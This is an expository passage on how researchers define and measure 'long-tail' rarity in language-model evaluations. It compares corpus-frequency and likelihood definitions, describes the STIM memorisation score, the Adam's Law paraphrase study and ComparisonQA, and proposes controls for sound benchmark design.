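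Rarity alone cannot explain the large drop in applied maths, because some of the changes also make the tasks harder. In base 2, 300 becomes 100101100, and arithmetic with nine digits takes more steps than arithmetic with three. Longer lists are harder for people to count too. Replacing a common fruit with an uncommon one comes closest to changing frequency alone, but Li and colleagues pooled all the variants of a task, so the scores in the table do not show how much this change contributed.

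These experiments define rarity by frequency, but they apply the definition to both entities and tasks. The less common items in the lists are rare entities, as in the closed-book tests. Base 2 and the unusual capitalisation rule are rare tasks, like the shift of 2 in the cipher experiments.

On the rarer version of the capitalisation task, the model's score rose by 26.4 points when it wrote out steps and fell by 39.7 points when it didn't. Li and colleagues suggest that the model can recall well-known titles in their usual form if it answers directly, whereas writing out steps gives it more chances to make mistakes. The unusual rule may also suit step-by-step work better, because the model can focus on a single word. Either way, the rise shows that a rarer version of a task isn't always harder.

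Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning in steps widens the accuracy gap between ordinary and rare inputs. In formula calculation, the gap was 50.5 percentage points with steps and 22.0 without. But as a share of accuracy on the ordinary formulas, the loss was smaller with steps (56% against 66%). Steps improved accuracy on both ordinary and rarer formulas, raising it from 11.3% to 39.3% on the rarer ones.

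### How STIM scores a token

To find out where errors came from, Li and colleagues developed STIM, short for Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization. For each token in an answer, it measures how closely the model's probabilities follow counts from the training corpus. The version for the words just before the token works as follows:

1. Take the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities at that point.
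2. Find the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus together with the token the model chose.
3. Count how often each of the 20 candidates follows this run in the corpus.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the 20 probabilities and the 20 counts.

A score of 1 means that the model ranks the candidates in the same order as their corpus counts, and a score near 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The example below uses invented numbers and has four candidates, instead of 20, for the next token after "appearing".

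| Candidate | Model's probability | Corpus count | Rank by model | Rank by corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 900 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 400 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 700 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of "6" and "4", so their correlation is 0.8. In a real case, OLMo 2 had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurred in a list. It wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times", and the "5" had a score of 0.81. Li and colleagues conclude that the model followed a familiar phrase instead of counting.

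STIM calculates two more scores in a similar way, one from the tokens in the question that most influenced the model and the other from influential tokens in the part of the answer it had already written. For the "5", these scores were only 0.03 and 0.24. The highest of the three scores indicates the main source of influence.

A second model identified the first faulty step in wrong answers, and the researchers applied STIM to that step. The main source of a wrong token was most often the words just before it, which accounted for up to 67% of wrong tokens. Scores were generally higher for the rarer inputs. High scores often went with correct answers on ordinary inputs, but more often went with errors on rare ones.

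These scores are correlations, so a high one does not prove that the model memorised anything. Any model that predicts ordinary text well should rank many tokens as the corpus does. The score is most informative when answering the question requires a different ranking, as in the pitanga example.

### The same problem in commoner words

Unlike these experiments, which all changed the numbers, the task or the answer, *Adam's Law* (April 2026) changes only the wording. The researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and had GPT-4o-mini write 20 paraphrases of each problem, half in common words and half in uncommon ones. For each problem, they selected the paraphrase with the highest word frequency and the one with the lowest. Three annotators compared both with the original, and the researchers kept only the 738 of 1,319 problems for which all three judged the meaning to be the same.

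| Model | Rarer words (%) | Commoner words (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55 | 71.54 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70 | 68.70 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 80.49 | 88.75 | 8.3 |

The difference did not shrink as models grew. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 5.2 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 7.6 points for the largest (72 billion). On multiple-choice questions about common sense, more common wording raised the scores of the three models tested by only about 2 points.

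*Adam's Law* also reports that when the models solved a problem phrased in rarer words, they always solved the version in more common words too. This is surprising, because rewording usually turns at least a few right answers into wrong ones.

### A word count that is also a likelihood

*Adam's Law* defines the frequency of a sentence with K words as the geometric mean of its words' frequencies:

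sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

Here f₁ is the first word's share of all the words in a reference corpus, and so on. The product inside the brackets is P₁(s), the probability of the sentence under a model that ignores context, which SLOR subtracts. Taking logarithms gives

log sentence frequency = log P₁(s) / K

The measure is therefore a length-normalised log-likelihood under a very simple language model, based on how common each word is, regardless of word order. That model's perplexity is one divided by the sentence frequency. The invented values for "cat" and "yak" from the discussion of SLOR show what the measure includes and leaves out.

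| Sentence | log P₁(s) | Average per word | Sentence frequency, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −26 | −6.50 | 1,503 |
| I saw a yak | −31 | −7.75 | 431 |
| Cat a saw I | −26 | −6.50 | 1,503 |

Under the frequency-based definition in *Adam's Law*, the scrambled sentence is exactly as common as the normal one. A likelihood-based definition differs only in the scoring model. GPT-2 would rank the scrambled sentence far below the other two.

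The appendix connects frequency to likelihood by splitting a model's average loss on a sentence (the negative log-likelihood per token) into the negative log of the sentence frequency, an error in the model's estimates of word frequency, and the effect of context. It then proves that the more common of two paraphrases has the higher likelihood if the difference in frequency is large enough to outweigh the other two terms. It describes the step from higher likelihood to better answers as an unproven hypothesis that the experiments support.

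An optional step moves the measure closer to the tested model's own distribution. The researchers prompt the model to continue texts from the dataset as stories, count the words in its output, and combine these counts with those from the web. They recommend this step because developers often keep the training text private.

### Whether the rarer wording was harder to read

GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use "less common, more complex words" in one set and "more common, simpler words" in the other, so the two sets differ in complexity as well as word frequency. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the school grade a reader needs, the maths problems averaged 4.4 in the versions with more common words and 6.4 in those with rarer words. The versions with rarer words also had slightly more deeply nested grammar.

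*Adam's Law* argues that complexity is separate from frequency because the two are very weakly correlated (−0.08 for the school grade). But a weak correlation does not rule out a consistent difference within pairs. Maths problems vary in reading level for many reasons, such as sentence length, and this variation can hide the fact that the rarer version of a problem is usually harder to read.

The researchers ran a better check for translation. They selected 144 pairs of English sentences whose two versions had equally deeply nested grammar. The more common version still led to better translations, by 4.8 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, so nested grammar does not explain the advantage there. The check did not control for long or difficult words, and it did not cover maths.

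Rare words tend to be longer and fewer people know them, so the effect of rarity is hard to separate from the effect of difficulty. Researchers could compare short rare words with longer common ones, or pair paraphrases with the same reading grade. If the 8-point difference remained, the models' limited exposure to the words would be a more likely cause than the complexity of the text.

The meaning may also have shifted despite the annotators' checks. One published translation example changes "Feral children" to "Untamed children", and "severe child abuse or trauma" to "intense child exploitation or mental harm". A faithful translation of the rarer version would lose points because the reference translation follows the original sentence. In a maths problem, a similar shift could change which calculation the text seems to require.

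## What a drop on the tail shows under each definition

The sentence about washing a bus with milk is in the tail only by likelihood, and the one about Ouagadougou may be in the tail only by frequency. Two tests that define the tail differently can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders, as the invented example below shows.

A test has 400 items, 100 for each combination of a common or rare entity with a usual or unusual statement about it. Model 1 has trouble with rare entities regardless of the statement, and Model 2 has trouble with unusual statements regardless of the entity.

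| Group | Example | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common entity, usual statement | The Great Lakes are in North America. | 90 | 90 |
| Common entity, unusual statement | The Great Lakes would not fit in a teacup. | 90 | 50 |
| Rare entity, usual statement | Tarapaca is in South America. | 50 | 90 |
| Rare entity, unusual statement | Tarapaca would not fit in a teacup. | 50 | 50 |

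The frequency tail consists of the two groups with rare entities. Suppose the likelihood tail consists of the two groups with unusual statements. (This is a simplification, because a real scoring model would also give lower scores to statements with rare names.)

| Items | Model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 70 | 70 |
| Head by frequency | 90 | 70 |
| Tail by frequency | 50 | 70 |
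| Head by likelihood | 70 | 90 |
| Tail by likelihood | 70 | 50 |

Model 2 is 20 points ahead on the frequency tail, and Model 1 is 20 points ahead on the likelihood tail. Each model drops by 40 points under one definition and not at all under the other, so a researcher who ran only one test would miss one model's weakness.

In real data, rare names and unusual statements tend to occur together. Suppose the first and last groups have 160 items each and the middle two have 40 each. Model 2 then falls from 82% on the frequency head to 58% on the frequency tail, even though the entity's rarity doesn't affect its accuracy. Model 1 shows the same 24-point drop under the likelihood-based definition. A drop under one definition can therefore be caused by the other kind of rarity.

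### Memory for facts and handling of unexpected text

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined it in 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers. Only about half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed. For a long-tail test, construct validity depends on which ability a drop in accuracy reflects.

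A drop on a frequency tail supports the claim that a model is less reliable on facts its training text seldom contained. This is a claim about memory, which here covers both storage and recall. The best argument for this definition is that researchers have found both a cause of the drop and a remedy. When Kandpal and colleagues removed documents from the training text, the model's knowledge of the corresponding facts declined. Supplying a relevant passage helped most with the rare facts. A fact's count in a given text also stays the same whichever model a researcher tests.

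A drop on a likelihood tail is evidence that a model does worse on text that is hard to predict. The main advantage of this definition is that it applies to any sentence, including one that names no entity. Godbole and Jia point out that it is hard to list every small way in which language can be rare. They expect language models to learn which features are rare because this improves their predictions. If so, one score can cover odd grammar, rare words and unexpected combinations. This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a system will handle unusual user input.

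What a drop shows depends as much on the task as on the definition. Hupkes and colleagues use the term covariate shift for a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to each input the same. Both kinds of long-tail test are meant to produce such a shift. A model that has learned a general rule for multiplication from common numbers can apply it to rare ones, so failure on the rare numbers is evidence that a model has not learned such a rule. No rule leads from the birthplaces of famous poets to that of an obscure one, so failure on the obscure poet shows only that the model could not produce the fact.

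Hupkes and colleagues also distinguish tests by the stage of training at which the shift occurs. In a Likelihood Split, the shift is between the fine-tuning examples and the test examples, and the researchers control both sets. In a closed-book test, the shift is between the pretraining corpus, which the researchers may never have seen, and the questions. A drop on SPIDER's tail is therefore evidence about what a model learned from a few thousand chosen examples, and a drop on PopQA about what it learned from a large part of the web.

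### Why neither drop isolates reasoning

A model can reason perfectly and still do worse on the tail. Suppose each yes/no question requires two facts. The model has a 90% chance of knowing any given fact on the head and a 70% chance on the tail, and it guesses if it lacks either fact. If the gaps in its knowledge are independent, its accuracy is 90.5% on the head and 74.5% on the tail, and missing knowledge causes the whole 16-point drop.

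Missing knowledge can cause a drop under both definitions, since an unusual statement may also require a fact the model lacks. *In Search of the Long-Tail* assumes that the tested models know the facts in LINT because their training data cover nearly everything on the web. Its appendix suggests checking this by counting how often the facts occur in training data. Such counts would help explain the drop, but they would not show whether GPT-4 knew a particular fact.

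The absence of a drop does not show good reasoning either. A model that guesses on every question scores the same on the head and the tail. Model 2 has no drop on the frequency tail, but it still gets 30% of those items wrong.

### Input likelihood and confidence in an answer

*In Search of the Long-Tail* describes the tail both as statements with low likelihood and as examples on which a model has low confidence. Likelihood and confidence are different quantities. The likelihood of an input x is P(x), the probability of the text itself. A model's confidence in an answer y is P(y | x), the probability of that answer given the input.

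"Is a dhak larger than a pandeiro?" is an unlikely question, but a model with information about both drums can give one answer a probability close to 100%. "Will this coin land heads or tails?" is an ordinary question, and a good model should give each answer a probability of about 50%. Selecting inputs with a low P(x) would therefore find the drum question, while selecting answers with a low P(y | x) would find the answers to the coin question.

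A model's confidence in its answer also differs from the frequency of the entity in the question. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and an entity's popularity by its links to Wikipedia pages in different languages. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity in the question and the one in the model's answer.

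The table shows how strongly confidence was associated with each popularity measure when the others were held constant. The ranges cover the models tested on each topic.

| Topic | Popularity of the entity in the question | Articles mentioning both entities |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.17 to 0.60 |
| Songs | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Basketball | 0.15 to 0.26 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

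For films and songs, confidence depended much more on the link between question and answer than on the popularity of the film or song. Basketball was different, probably because few articles mention both a player and the city in the answer, which leaves little variation to measure.

Roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the topic, named an entity more popular than the correct one. For example, when asked who directed a film, a model may name a more famous director. Confidence in wrong answers averaged 0.765 across the models and topics, so a tail defined by low confidence would exclude many errors.

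Repeating a question may not expose such errors. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes cases where a model answers a repeated question consistently but gives conflicting answers to related questions. Facts with poor agreement across related questions had a median popularity of about 4 on a ten-point scale, compared with about 7 for those with good agreement. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the popularity ratings, so they are weaker evidence about rarity than corpus counts would be.

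A model's confidence can change even when the question stays the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers up to 60% confidence when the answers were their own, but close to zero when a user had supplied them.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares likelihood and confidence as ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, using 14 pairs of English datasets. Likelihood was better at detecting a change in background features such as style, and confidence was better at detecting a change in meaning, such as a new category of request. Both generally failed on challenge sets, which researchers design to expose a model's weaknesses. So low likelihood is a poor substitute for low confidence, and neither reliably identifies the inputs on which a model will fail.

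Accuracy also has to be measured separately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) Brier score, 0.103. A human tester scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly.

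### When a model scores its own test

If the tested model also scored the inputs, selecting the tail this way may contribute to the drop. GPT-2 was at little or no disadvantage on the Likelihood Splits it had scored, but the text it scored consisted of database questions without their answers. The risk is greater when the scored text states the fact being tested.

LINK scores facts written as sentences, such as "Butter is an ingredient in saag chicken." The log-likelihood of this sentence is the sum of two parts:

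log P(sentence) = log P(opening) + log P(dish | opening)

Suppose a model gives the opening "Butter is an ingredient in" a log-probability of −15. It then gives −9 to a dish that it has learned to connect with butter and −13 to an equally rare dish for which it has not learned the connection. The full sentences total −24 and −28, so the second is more likely to end up in the tail because the model lacks the fact. If researchers then test the same model on that fact, its failure is partly a result of how they selected the sentence.

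Using a different scoring model reduces the problem but does not remove it, because two models may lack the same facts. For example, LINK used LLaMA-7B to rank its statements, and one of the models later tested on LINT was Llama 2 70B, from the same family.

Corpus counts avoid this circularity because they do not depend on what a model has learned. The optional step in *Adam's Law* partly reintroduces it by adding word counts from the tested model's own output.

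The likelihoods a model assigns to its own inputs are still useful to a developer who runs only that model. If its accuracy falls on unlikely inputs, the developer can have the system search for information or ask a person when the likelihood is low. But these likelihoods are unsuitable for ranking several models, because each model would have a different tail and so be tested on different inputs. A fair comparison requires the same scoring model and the same list of items for every model.

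### Comparisons over time

A likelihood tail changes when researchers replace the scoring model. GPT-2, released in 2019, would probably give a low likelihood to a question about COVID-19 booster doses, whereas a model trained a few years later would predict the wording easily. If researchers rescored the same dataset with the newer model, accuracy on the tail could change only because the tail contained different questions.

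If researchers define the tail as a fixed share of the dataset, such as the lowest-scoring 25%, there will also always be a tail, however well the scoring model predicts text. A persistent gap between head and tail could then hide large improvements on the original tail items. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the list of tail items and testing every later model on it, though the list would still reflect what was unlikely under a model from a particular year.

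A frequency tail depends on a corpus or a date. A name's count in one version of C4 is fixed, but its Wikipedia page views change over time. Even a fixed count becomes a worse guide to what models have seen as developers train them on newer and larger collections of text. Badhe and colleagues warn that text written by models may gradually replace rare facts on the web with generic statements, which would make those facts rarer in later corpora. They also point out that a fact can be rare on the web but basic knowledge in a field such as materials science, so the tail also depends on the subject.

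Publishing a test can also make its contents less rare. If a benchmark's questions and answers enter a later training corpus, a model may memorise them, even though the facts are still rare by the old counts. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for this contamination and keeping some items private.

Researchers often cannot make such checks because they do not have the training data. Hupkes and colleagues call a shift "assumed" if a study has not verified how the test data differ from the training data. Their review found that such studies had become more common, probably because training corpora had grown so large and were often private. LINT's results for GPT-4 are an example, since nobody outside OpenAI can check whether LINT's tail statements were rarer than its head statements in GPT-4's training text.

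### Controls for a sound test

Few long-tail tests include all of the following controls, but each one removes a different explanation for a drop.

1. **Vary one kind of rarity and match the other.** To study the effect of rare entities, researchers can write many statements about common and rare ones, then compare only those with similar likelihoods. To study the effect of likelihood, they can keep the entity and change what the sentence says about it. They should report all four groups from the example separately, since averages can hide where a model fails.
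2. **Test the required knowledge separately.** Bean and colleagues recommend this for any benchmark that requires knowledge it is not meant to measure. On LINT, researchers would keep only the statements whose intermediate facts the model knew. This may leave few tail items, so the test has to start with more of them.
3. **Match length and difficulty.** The head and tail items should have similar lengths and need the same number of steps. Li and colleagues' tests of STIM pooled less common items with longer numbers and lists, so their drops cannot be put down to rarity alone. Human scores help to detect differences in difficulty if people and models have the same access to a search engine.
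4. **Check the labels equally in both groups.** Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes/no questions in both head and tail, but 2% of the head labels and 10% of the tail labels are wrong. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels, its measured accuracy is 88.4% on the head and 82.0% on the tail. LINT's crowd workers checked about as many head statements as tail statements.
5. **Use enough items, and avoid scores close to 0% or 100%.** On LINT, Llama 2's score under the strict rule fell from 0.56% to 0.27%, which *In Search of the Long-Tail* reports as a relative drop of 52%. These percentages correspond to about 11 correct statements on the head and 5 on the tail, too few to show that Llama 2 generalises worse than GPT-4. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
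6. **Read the wrong answers.** They may reveal a cause unrelated to rarity, such as an answer in the wrong format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a structured format, which can be difficult for a model in itself.

The closest published example of the first control is *ComparisonQA*, a dataset of 283,455 multiple-choice questions by Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024). They argue that earlier comparisons were unreliable because the questions about common and rare entities were different and might not have been equally hard. In their dataset, each question applies to two entities of the same type, such as two universities, and has a different answer for each. The common entity has many facts in DBpedia and the rare one has few.

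GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from descriptions of both entities, with instructions to avoid giveaways such as asking where the Sydney O-Class Tram ran when only one option mentioned Sydney. Three postgraduate students then checked 200 of the pairs and judged 95.5% of the questions to be sound for both entities.

All the models did worse on the rare entities. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.8%, so its error rate more than doubled. With solved examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 61.0%. A difference in the questions can't explain these drops, so they are better evidence that entity frequency affects accuracy than a comparison of unrelated questions would be.

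Although the questions were matched, the versions with rare entities were probably also less likely as text. Zong and colleagues used perplexity to measure the open models' uncertainty, and it was higher for the rare entities in every model. For Gemma 2 (9B), it rose from 125 to 211. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the two kinds of rarity. Researchers could do so by selecting pairs with similar perplexities and checking whether the drop remains.

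Another way to check whether frequency and likelihood tests measure the same thing is to compare their results across many models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on tests of one ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Researchers could give twenty models both kinds of long-tail test and correlate the drops from head to tail. Correlating the tail scores instead would be less informative, because a stronger model will usually do better on both tests. But a drop is the difference between two uncertain scores, so each test would need many items to measure it precisely.
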